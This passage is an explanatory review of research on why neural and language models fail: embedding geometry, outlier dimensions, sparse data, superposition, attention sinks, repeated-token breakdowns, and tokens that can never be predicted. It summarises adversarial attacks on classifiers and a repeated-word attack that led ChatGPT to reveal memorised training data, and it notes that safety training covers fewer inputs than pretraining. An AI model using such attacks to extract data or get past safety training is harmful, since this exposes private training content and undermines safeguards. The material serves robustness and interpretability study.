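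*Curved Inference* (2025), a study of how vectors move through a model's layers, similarly notes that Robinson and colleagues examined embeddings outside any context, and that the singularities may or may not persist once the model processes a prompt.

Robinson and colleagues also expect responses to vary when someone repeats a prompt containing an irregular token. But the model looks up the same vectors each time, so any differences between the responses would have to come from random sampling or rounding. An irregular token could make such differences more likely only if it led the model to give several next tokens similar probabilities, and the geometry of the embedding table does not show that it does.

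The poster suggests that irregular tokens may explain glitch tokens. The published list of irregular tokens for GPT-2 gives little support for this. It contains ordinary words such as "Disney", "Georgia" and "playground", but neither " SolidGoldMagikarp" nor " TheNitromeFan". An under-trained token can have a useless vector without having an unusual number of neighbours.

A direct test would be to replace an irregular token with a synonym of similar frequency across many prompts and measure how much the output probabilities change. Doing the same with pairs of regular tokens would show how much change is normal.

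### Rare words and crowded embeddings

Training spaces the embeddings unevenly, partly because some words are much more common than others. In 2019, Gao and colleagues described a "representation degeneration problem", in which a language model's embeddings become too similar and form a narrow cone.

*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) traced the degeneration of token embeddings to rare tokens. Training pushes their embeddings away from the context vectors, much as it does with the output embeddings of unused tokens. The paper concludes that the rare embeddings degenerate first and then affect the rest. Freezing the rare embeddings during training was enough to reduce the degeneration across the whole vocabulary. The paper also introduces a training method that weakens only the part of the update responsible for the degeneration.

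This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the geometry changed when only the training procedure's handling of rare tokens was altered and the model and its text stayed the same. It also shows that the irregularity can be remedied without more data.

Later work found that embeddings do not always form a cone. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) studied models such as BERT, which process a whole text at once. Further training on a particular task could collapse these models' embeddings into a narrow cone, with words of similar frequency grouped together. The embeddings of BART, which has one part to process text and another to generate it, did not collapse.

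This kind of crowding might make some tokens irregular, because a dense group of rare tokens can change the slope of the neighbour count. Comparing each irregular token's frequency with its neighbours' frequencies would show whether this happens.

### Outlier dimensions

Frequency also affects individual coordinates. In many transformers, a few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, have far larger values than all the others. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling them significantly disrupted BERT, even though this changed less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters. The outliers appeared in six models of the BERT family and in four other transformers, including GPT-2, although the effect of disabling them varied. The researchers attributed the outliers to large scaling factors and offsets in the same coordinate throughout the model. In BERT, these scaling factors and offsets belong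 to LayerNorm.

*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) found that the size of the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa correlated with how often a token occurred in the training text. The paper therefore attributes the outliers to the very uneven frequencies of words, and not to the transformer design itself, which had seemed to be the cause.

The correlation does not establish that token frequency causes the outliers. For some outliers, the effect on performance was greatest in the middle layers, where the correlation with frequency was also highest. For others, the effect grew towards the final layers even as the correlation weakened. Frequency alone may not explain this second group. Training the same architecture on text with more even token frequencies would provide stronger evidence.

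More recent work supports the link with frequency but suggests that the outliers are useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that the last layer of many modern language models has outlier dimensions, which take extreme values for most inputs and help the model favour common words.

Suppose, for example, that one coordinate of the final vector is always about 50. If the output embeddings of common tokens have a value of 0.1 in that coordinate and those of rare tokens have 0, this coordinate adds 50 × 0.1 = 5 to the logit of every common token. All else being equal, the softmax then makes a common token e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as a rare one. When a rare token fits the context better, the other coordinates together have to raise its logit by more than 5 relative to those of the common tokens to make it more probable. The 2025 paper reports that they can outweigh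 the outliers in such cases.

If this account is right, models develop outlier dimensions in response to their training data, but not because the data has gaps. Adding more text of the same kind would not remove these dimensions, because common words would still appear far more often than rare ones.

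## Can thin training data make ordinary-looking inputs fragile?

Most sentences contain no glitch token, but almost every long sentence combines tokens in a way the model never saw in training. Researchers have proved that, for a simple kind of data, too few examples can make a classifier fragile on ordinary inputs. It is less clear whether this happens in language models, because they can generalise well across gaps in their data and because a shortage of room inside the model could cause similar faults.

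### Almost every combination is new

Qwen2-0.5B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, which can form 3.5 × 10¹⁵ different three-token sequences. A training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens contains at most 1.3 trillion of them, or one in 2,700. For four-token sequences, it contains at most one in 410 million. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are ordinary phrases.

The same is true of vectors. If training examples are spread evenly through a cube, a smaller cube containing 1% of them must have sides 10% as long in two dimensions, 95% as long in 100 dimensions, and 99.5% as long in the 896 dimensions of Qwen2-0.5B. Even the examples nearest to a point are therefore not very close to it. More data hardly helps, because halving the distance between neighbours in 100 dimensions takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many examples. Real activations are not spread evenly and vary mainly in fewer directions,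 which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Low density is thus normal for a high-dimensional model and can't by itself be a fault. The model's error between training examples depends on how quickly its output and the right answer change. Suppose neither changes by more than K per unit of distance, and the model is right at a training example. Its error at a distance r from that example is then at most 2Kr. If K is small, the model can be nearly right even in the middle of a wide gap.

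Structure in the data also helps a model learn from sparse examples. If the right answer is a weighted sum of 10,000 coordinates, 10,000 suitable examples determine all the weights, even though they leave nearly the whole space empty. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that when a flat boundary separates two classes by a wide enough margin, the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier need not depend on the dimension.

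### When one example is enough, and when it isn't

The clearest case of thin data causing fragility comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their Gaussian model, a label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is a fixed vector of length √d that the learner doesn't know, g is noise with a standard normal distribution in each of the d coordinates, and σ is the strength of the noise. The learner must predict y from x.

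Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5, and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. Each coordinate of an example then contains a signal of size 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. From a single labelled example, the learner computes w = yx, and it classifies a new input x′ by the sign of w · x′. Each coordinate is only weak evidence of the label, but w · x′ combines the evidence from all 10,000. The score in favour of the right label averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough for an error of at most 1%, with high probability, as long as σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4).

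Now suppose an attacker can change each coordinate of the new input by up to ε = 0.25, a twentieth of the noise. The most harmful change moves every coordinate against the sign of its weight in w. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, about 0.25 × 40,700 ≈ 10,200. That cancels the average score, so the classifier fails about half the time.

A random change of the same size typically moves the score by only about 130, because its effects mostly cancel out. The fragility is therefore limited to rare, carefully chosen directions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for some learning problems, protecting against every small change takes more data than ordinary learning, but protecting against nearly all of them does not.

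The attack works because w consists mostly of noise from the one training example. More examples average this noise out. The table shows how many examples the averaging method needs for an error of at most 1% when σ = ½d^(1/4), so σ = 5 for 10,000 dimensions.

| Dimensions | Examples needed without an attack | Examples needed if each coordinate may change by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 |
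| 1,000,000 | 1 | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 | about 120 |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this kind of growth is unavoidable. For ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, averaging succeeds with

n ≥ c ε²√d

examples, where c is a constant. If θ is random and σ is a suitable constant times d^(1/4), every possible learning method fails with

n ≤ c′ ε²√d / log d

examples, where c′ is another constant. "Fails" here means an expected error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 under attack, which is hardly better than guessing.

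For 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.25, ε²√d is 6.25, and dividing by log d, about 9.2, gives 0.68. Unless c′ is at least 1.5, the second bound covers less than one example, so it rules out nothing at this size. The result describes how the number of examples required grows with dimension. Ignoring the logarithm, 100 times as many dimensions require ten times as many examples.

This fragility is strictly a data artefact, because the same learning method becomes robust with more examples. It also affects ordinary-looking inputs, since the attacker's change is much smaller than the noise already in every input.

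The classifier's design can also determine whether a shortage of data causes fragility, even when the training examples are the same. In another model of data that Schmidt and colleagues studied, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to withstand an attack. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1, it needs no more examples than it would without an attacker, because the rounding removes small changes. The researchers saw a similar benefit on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white.

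### What happened when researchers added data

Schmidt and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to mislead it. The network classified 47% of altered test images correctly, the best published result at the time, but its accuracy on altered training images was about 50 percentage points higher. A gap of this kind suggests that the network had too few training examples.

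The extra examples don't need labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) shows that one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to √d are enough for robustness in the Gaussian model. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved a similar result and beat the best earlier results on CIFAR-10 by more than five percentage points by adding 500,000 unlabelled images. This suggests that robustness is limited more by too little information about how inputs vary than by too few labels.

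In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models on up to 300 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Their best model classified 74% of attacked images correctly, three percentage points more than the previous record. A formula they fitted to many smaller training runs predicts that this accuracy will level off near 90%, however much data and computing power developers use.

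This limit may not reflect a fault in the models. Based on a small test with human volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because the attack changes some images so much that the original label no longer fits. The gap between 74% and 90% is harder to attribute to the images, and closing it with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. More data clearly helps, but at this rate it is not a practical solution.

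Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered the test images visibly, for example with geometric masks or changes of style, instead of searching for the most damaging tiny change. The success rate of these alterations was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. Their fitted line falls from about 36% for the smallest training set to 23% for the largest. The success rate was 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters.

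The effect of data may be even smaller than 3.2 points, because models with more data also tended to be larger. Data quality also seems to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on carefully selected data, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but didn't match it. But the 36 models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish what made any one of them robust.

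*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) seems at first to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. It proves that if the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of data, robustness requires no additional examples, up to a constant factor. Provided that some classifier in the class makes no mistakes even under attack, reaching an error of at most e takes about v/e examples with or without an attacker, where v is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility.

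Both results can be true because the second one involves so many examples. Linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have a VC dimension equal to the number of coordinates. For 10,000 coordinates and an error of 1%, the general guarantee requires about a million examples, multiplied by some constant. In the Gaussian model, one example is enough without an attack, and three are enough with an attack. Ordinary learning takes so few examples there that the extra ones needed for robustness are noticeable. The worst possible distribution already requires so many that robustness adds relatively few. Hanneke and Shaeiri's method also differs from ordinary adversarial training because it lets many classifiers vote, each trained on a random selection of about half the examples.

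These studies concern images or abstract vectors, and it isn't clear how far their results apply to text, where an attacker replaces whole tokens and can't shift every coordinate slightly. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger language models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in 2023 that a language model's safety training covers fewer kinds of input than its pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns from a very large body of text. The model may therefore understand some inputs well without having learned to respond to them safely.

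### Holes in text autoencoders

In *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, Li, Peng and Lin (2021) looked directly for gaps in the latent space of variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder, which turns a sentence into a region around one point in latent space, and a decoder, which turns a point back into a sentence. They trained five types of VAE on each of four collections of text, producing 20 models, each with a 32-dimensional latent space.

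They moved through each space in very small steps and compared the decoder's output at neighbouring points. For each step they calculated

ratio = distance between outputs / distance between latent points

and counted a point as part of a hole if this ratio was unusually large. "Unusually large" meant above Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the values that cut off the lowest and the highest quarter of all ratios.

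By this definition, holes were common. In one search, the researchers found more than 200 along 85 short paths, all inside a cube with sides of about 0.1 in a space more than 5 wide. Neighbouring points could produce unrelated sentences. One hole gave "the bridge was an old gentleman", while a normal point next to it gave "a married couple is resting".

However, the definition compares each step only with other steps in the same model, so even a very smooth decoder would have some holes. If the ratios were normally distributed, 0.35% of them would count as holes, and if they were exponentially distributed, 4.8% would. The density of holes is therefore a poor measure of how steep the decoder is in absolute terms.

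Li and colleagues also tested whether holes are vacant, meaning that the model has stored no useful information there. They used a GPT model to measure the perplexity of sentences generated from holes, from normal points next to them, and from the same positions in an untrained VAE. Lower perplexity indicates more natural text. Sentences from holes had 1% to 15% higher perplexity than those from normal points, a statistically significant difference in 18 of the 20 models. But sentences from the untrained VAEs had perplexity 2 to 61 times higher than those from holes.

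The holes are therefore not empty, in the sense that training still affects what the decoder writes from them. But this conclusion is limited. A trained decoder has learned English grammar, so it will probably write something more like English than an untrained decoder's random words from almost any point, even one far from every training sentence. To support a sparse-data explanation, we would need to know how many training sentences the encoder placed near a hole, which the test doesn't measure.

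Of the four collections, the one from Wikipedia had 1.13 million training sentences and the others had 100,000 each. Training on the larger Wikipedia collection didn't lead to fewer holes or better sentences. Li and colleagues suggest that variety of topics matters more than size, since Wikipedia covers far more subjects than the restaurant and business reviews in one of the smaller collections. If they are right, the Wikipedia collection may still have covered its subjects more thinly. A fairer test would be to train the same VAE on larger and larger samples of a single collection.

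These results don't carry over directly to language models. A VAE encodes a whole sentence as one vector. Its training pushes these vectors towards a standard bell-shaped distribution so that users can later decode a random point from it, which makes every point in that area a valid input. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, and it isn't trained to handle points that no prompt produces. The VAEs in this study also used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token after another, not transformers.

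### Superposition as a rival explanation

Fragility could also come from superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, because the stored features interfere with one another. Heimersheim and Mendel used superposition to explain plateaus in GPT-2.

Suppose a model has only two dimensions and stores three features in the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, 0.87). A feature counts as present if the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction is above 0.3.

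| Features in the input | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C | Model detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 0.35 | (0.35, 0) | 0.35 | 0.175 | −0.175 | A |
| C at strength 0.35 | (−0.175, 0.30) | −0.175 | 0.175 | 0.35 | C |
| A and C, both at 0.35 | (0.175, 0.30) | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.175 | B |

The model recognises A and C correctly when each appears alone. When they appear together, they produce exactly the same activation as B, so the model detects B, which is absent, and misses A and C. With a third dimension, it could represent all three separately.

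In a larger model, as in the Gaussian model, many small effects that normally cancel can become harmful when someone lines them up. If 100 features each overlap with a target by 0.05 and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the reading for the target rises by 0.5. If the overlaps had random signs and nobody chose the changes to match them, the reading would typically change by only about 0.05.

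Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. A network can store more features when they are rare, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced superposition.

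The evidence for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, was less direct. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in this model, so they estimated it with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for robust versions of the model, which suggests less superposition, but the researchers acknowledge that such indirect measures may be incomplete.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more precise test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built a small network that had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in its favour. Because every input has an exact answer, they could check whether a change had fooled the network or altered the right answer. They also calculated from the network's weights which small change should work best. Attacks found by automatic search closely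 matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any strength tested. In this network, having too few dimensions was enough to cause fragility.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, when this layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted much of an attack's side effects on the other classes (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. But attacks still succeeded against the wider models, so something other than this overlap must also make image models fragile. The researchers conclude that superposition is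 a sufficient but not a necessary cause.

Other studies find a less consistent link between robustness and superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. If the task is simple for the size of the network, adversarial training can increase the number of stored features.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers an explanation for the cases where superposition does fall. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to store. On this account, the network becomes robust by discarding easily disturbed information, and the reduced overlap is partly a by-product. However, the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the permitted attack was big enough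 to erase or imitate a weak feature completely. The weak features were therefore of little use under attack, so the experiment doesn't show that the same thing happens with more natural data.

### Where capacity and data are hard to separate

Superposition depends on the training data as well as the architecture. The width of a model limits how many features fit at right angles, while the data determine how many features are worth storing and which ones can safely overlap. In the example with A, B and C, the mistake adds almost nothing to the training loss if A and C never occur together in training. If they often did, training would push their directions apart or make the model drop a feature. The fault therefore requires both too little room for the features and a combination that is missing from the training data.

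Gorton and Lewis's main experiment does not separate these two causes, because they varied superposition by changing the training data. If two features each occur independently in 10% of inputs, they occur together in only 1%. A network trained on such data stores more features, but its training examples contain fewer combinations of them. Either could make it more fragile. Adding more text or images of the same kind would not help much, because the rare combinations would remain equally rare. Adversarial training can help because it adds different examples, including combinations that ordinary data rarely contain.

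Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the width of their small network while keeping the kind of data the same. But they also found that the data shape the overlaps. When certain inputs often occurred together, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features in nearly the same way, and an attack on one usually worked on another. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that widening a network also increases its general capacity, so it remains unknown whether reducing overlap in a model of fixed width would make it more robust without harming its performance.

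Some overlap is certain in language models. Llama 3 8B, for example, has more than 128,000 output embeddings with 4,096 dimensions each, so they can't all be orthogonal. It is less certain that the model also stores its internal features as overlapping directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to several unrelated features for other reasons.

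## Which weaknesses come from the architecture?

More training data might remove a failure seen in a trained model, so the failure alone doesn't show that the architecture is at fault. The evidence is stronger if researchers can explain how the design causes the failure, correctly predict when it appears, and remove it by changing the design. They have done at least part of this for failures on long runs of one token, for long prompts that the model can't tell apart, and for tokens that can never be its top prediction.

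### Why attention heads use a sink

Because softmax weights add up to one, an attention head must distribute its full weight across tokens even when it has no useful information to add. In most language models, heads in this situation put the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. This token's value vectors are unusually short, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

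In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention weight on average. 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in Llama 3 8B had one. With random tokens instead of real text, the figures were still 70% and 91%.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax makes attention sinks unavoidable in one artificial task. Each sequence starts with a marker that carries no content, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker, and at every other position it must output zero.

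Suppose a model with a single attention layer solves this task almost perfectly, but at some ordinary position it puts a fixed share of its attention weight on ordinary tokens. Its output there must be close to zero, so the value matrix has to map those tokens to vectors close to zero. But the model uses the same value matrix at the trigger, so it can't output their average there. The weight therefore has to go to the marker, whose share at every ordinary position must approach 100% as the permitted error shrinks. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and at one position.

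Ran-Milo also proved that the task needs no sink if ReLU replaces softmax. The attention weights then don't have to add up to one, so they can all be zero. In experiments, softmax models developed strong sinks and ReLU models solved the task without them.

The theorem covers only models built entirely from attention layers, whereas language models also have feed-forward layers and a residual stream. Still, some attention heads in real language models behave much as the task requires. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but dormant on ordinary text.

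Sinks are also learned. Gu and colleagues trained small models with the Llama design, and sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, and not at all when the training set was too small. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 15% to 41%, and changing the data or the training objective could move the sink to another position. But when Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function and left out the normalisation, no sinks appeared in models with up to a billion parameters. Softmax therefore encourages sinks to form, and training determines when and where they form.

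### When repeated tokens look like the start of a text

A sink is useful as long as the model can tell which token comes first. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) linked mistakes about which token is first to a known failure, in which a model asked to repeat a word many times may break off and write unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT could reveal memorised training data in this situation.

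Llama 2 adds no position vector to its embeddings, so its first layer has to identify the first token. According to Yona and colleagues, the heads in this layer tend to give more weight to other tokens than to the current one. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the first token puts all its weight on itself, and the result marks it as first. In the next layer, two neurons respond to this mark and make the token's vector extremely long. Later layers then use that token as the sink.

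A run of identical tokens produces the same mark. If every token has the same value vector v, the output of attention is

Σⱼ aⱼ v = v Σⱼ aⱼ = v,

because the weights add up to one. This is exactly the output for a single token on its own, however long the run is. If k other tokens come before n repetitions and all scores are equal, the other tokens receive a share of k/(k + n). For k = 10, that is 50% after 10 repetitions and 2% after 500. Yona and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the vector at the end of the run approaches the vector the model would compute for that token alone.

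The experiments support this account. In Llama 1, 2 and 3 and in Mistral 7B, the vectors of repeated tokens grew to about the length of the first token's vector, after hundreds of repetitions in one model and thousands in others. When Yona and colleagues set the outputs of the one or two responsible neurons to zero, the vectors of both the first token and the repeated tokens became much shorter, so the same neurons cause both effects.

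A comparison by Gu and colleagues supports the link to the architecture. When the input was a single repeated token, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell to 0% in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but only to 62% in GPT2-XL. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, so repeated tokens are no longer identical when they enter the first layer. Gu and colleagues prove that in models without these position vectors, all the repeated tokens have the same internal vectors, so each attracts attention. If a head spread its weight evenly over 64 repeated tokens, the first would receive about 7% on average, far below the 30% threshold for a sink. However, GPT2-XL also differs from the other models in age and training data, and the test measured sinks, not unrelated text.

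Yona and colleagues propose a correction for models that are already trained. It copies the responsible neuron's activation at the second token, where there is normally no sink, to every later position, so that only the true first token can become a sink. This prevented the failure in the examples they give. On five standard tests, the scores of Llama 1 and Llama 2 changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, which Yona and colleagues consider negligible.

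They acknowledge that the correction doesn't remove the underlying weakness, because the first layer still can't distinguish a long run from a single token. The explanation also has gaps. A few words produced no sink in Llama 2 however often they were repeated in the test, the first layer of the other models worked differently, and it is unclear how sinks lead to the release of training data.

Training data may contribute more than the mathematics implies. Developers usually join documents and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so a piece can begin with any token. A model trained this way has to learn to recognise a first token by its position. If every piece began with the same special marker, the model could recognise the sink by the marker's embedding, and might not mistake a run of another token for it. The confusion in the first layer would remain, but it might become harmless.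 Training two otherwise identical models, one with the marker and one without, would test this.

### Giving attention a way to do nothing

If sinks exist because a head can't switch itself off, a head with an off switch shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added such a switch, called a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W)

Here Y is the output of an attention head, X is the normalised vector at the current position, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function. If the gate's values are close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, regardless of which positions it attends to.

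Qiu and colleagues trained models with and without gates on the same data. Averaged across layers, the first token received 46.7% of the attention weight without gates and 4.8% with them. In one layer, its share fell from 83% to 4%. Because the training data was the same, the difference must come from the architecture.

The gated models also performed slightly better. In models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate reduced perplexity from 6.18 to 6.13 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.1% to 59.6%. Qiu and colleagues made the feed-forward layers narrower to keep the number of parameters the same, so the improvement does not come from a larger model. The gate also made training more stable.

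A weaker sink doesn't necessarily prevent the repeated-token failure. The gate depends only on the vector at the current position, so identical tokens get identical gates, and a long run still comes to resemble a single token. But a gated model may have no neurons that turn such a token into a sink, and then the resemblance might be harmless. Researchers could test this by giving long runs of one token to gated and ungated models trained in the same way.

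### Long prompts that end in nearly the same vector

Repetition can also hide a difference between two prompts. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a prompt with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They proved that the vectors at the end of the two prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, which they call representational collapse.

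Like Pasten and colleagues in their continuity theorem, Barbero and colleagues rely on attention being an average. In a long text, an extra copy of the last token hardly changes this average. The prompts with and without the extra copy end in the same token, so their final vectors are nearly equal when they enter the next layer, where the same argument applies.

In a simple example, a prompt contains ten instruction tokens, each with a value of 0, followed by n ones, each with a value of 1. An attention head that gives every token equal weight outputs n/(n + 10). The table shows whether the computer can still distinguish this output from the output for n + 1 ones.

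| Number of ones | Output | Output with one more 1 | In BF16 | In FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50000 | 0.52381 | Different | Different |
| 50 | 0.83333 | 0.83607 | Different | Different |
| 100 | 0.90909 | 0.90991 | Same | Different |
| 500 | 0.98039 | 0.98043 | Same | Same |

Once the two outputs are the same, no later layer can recover the difference, so the model has to give the same answer to both prompts. If the question is how many ones there are, at least one answer is wrong. FP32 would only postpone the problem in this example to around 13,000 ones. A real model has many heads with unequal weights, so it may lose the difference at a lower or higher count.

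Barbero and colleagues found that in Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors for two such prompts was close to the limit of precision after about 50 repeated digits. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied. When they asked the model to copy a long series of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a series of ones that ended in a single 0. It began to answer "1" when the series was about 300 digits long. The model found a 0 more easily at the start of the series. A token near the beginning can influence the final vector by more routes, because every later token can pass its information on. In a model with three attention layers and a text of five tokens, there are 15 routes from the first token to the final vector and only one from the last. The researchers use this count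 in an upper limit on each token's influence, but the attention weights on the routes also matter.

The Gemini result is weaker evidence of collapse than the Gemma measurements. A hint that the digit might not be a 1 helped considerably, so the model could still find the 0 at those lengths. When the task was to count or add up ones, the most common answer was 100, whatever the right answer was. Barbero and colleagues infer from this that the model was estimating rather than counting. The preference for a round number presumably comes from the model's training text.

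The collapse doesn't depend on training. Barbero and colleagues observed it in single attention layers with random, untrained vectors, using each of three common ways of representing position and also using none. Gaps in training data can't explain the collapse in layers that were never trained. But training can change the input length at which the collapse matters, because a trained head can focus on one token much more strongly than a random one.

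The proof assumes that the influence of position fades to zero with distance. Pasten and colleagues object that standard language models don't satisfy this assumption, and Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that it may not always hold for rotary encodings. Pasten and colleagues' continuity theorem doesn't require the assumption, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on it.

A change of design should help if dilution is the cause. Barbero and colleagues suggest sliding-window attention, where each token attends only to a limited number of recent tokens. With a window of 100 tokens and equal weights, a single token keeps 1% of the attention however long the text becomes. But a window can't solve the counting problem. If the windows at the end of a prompt contain only ones, a run of 10,000 and a run of 10,001 look the same.

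Another option is to multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length. Suppose one token has a score 2 points higher than each of n others. With ordinary softmax, its weight is e²/(e² + n), which is 6.9% for n = 100 and 0.07% for n = 10,000. Multiplying the scores changes e² to about n², so the weight becomes n²/(n² + n), or 99% and 99.99%, and no longer shrinks as the text grows. This change made models much more sensitive in Pasten and colleagues' test with zeros, which supports the proposed mechanism, but a more sensitive model is not necessarily more accurate.

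### Tokens that can never be the top prediction

The output layer has a weakness that follows from simple geometry. Ignoring any added offset, a token's logit is the product of its output embedding and the final vector h. Suppose a model has two dimensions and five tokens, with these output embeddings:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0), C = (0, 1), D = (0, −1), E = (0.1, 0.1)

The first four form a square, and E lies inside it. E is therefore a weighted average of the others:

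E = 0.3A + 0.2B + 0.3C + 0.2D

The same is true of the logits. For every h, the logit of E is this weighted average of the other four logits, and an average can't be greater than the largest number in it. If h = (1, 1), for example, the logits are 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0.2. At best, E ties with the others, when h is zero. A program that always picks the most probable token therefore can't choose E except in that tie, whatever the prompt and however good the earlier layers are. One that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities can still choose E, because its probability can reach about 20%.

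A token is unreachable, meaning it can never have the highest logit, if its output embedding lies inside the convex hull of the others, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. More dimensions give the vectors more room to avoid this. Making all the output embeddings the same length would prevent it, because every token would then have the highest logit when the hidden state h points in the direction of its embedding.

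Some models add a learned offset, called a bias, to each logit. A bias of 0.5 for E would make it the top prediction when h is zero. But normalisation can keep h away from zero. If h always has length √2, as it does after RMSNorm in two dimensions with γ = 1, E could still never be the top prediction, because its logit is at most 0.7 while the highest of the others is at least 1.

In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) looked for tokens that can never be the top prediction in 150 published models. For each token, they first ran a quick search for a vector h that would make it the top prediction. If the search failed, they used linear programming, which either finds such a vector or proves that none exists within the chosen limits.

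None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unreachable token. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did, all from one collection of 32 models with 512 dimensions. Other translation models of about the same width had none, so limited width alone does not explain the fault.

Training seems to contribute, since rare tokens were the most likely to be unreachable or to need a long search. Grivas and colleagues also expect no unreachable tokens among 10,000 random vectors with more than about 30 dimensions. The embeddings in these models have more dimensions than that, so training must have moved some of them inside the hull. This fits with how training pushes the output embeddings of unused tokens in similar directions. Chance also matters. The quick search left 8, 3 and 366 tokens unresolved in three versions of one translation model that differed only in their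 random starting weights.

The fault made little practical difference. Most of the unreachable tokens were single characters or meaningless fragments. Only two were the beginnings of real words, and the models could write those words with other tokens. Grivas and colleagues conclude that most developers don't need to worry about the problem. They didn't test today's much larger language models, but anyone can apply the method to a model with public weights.

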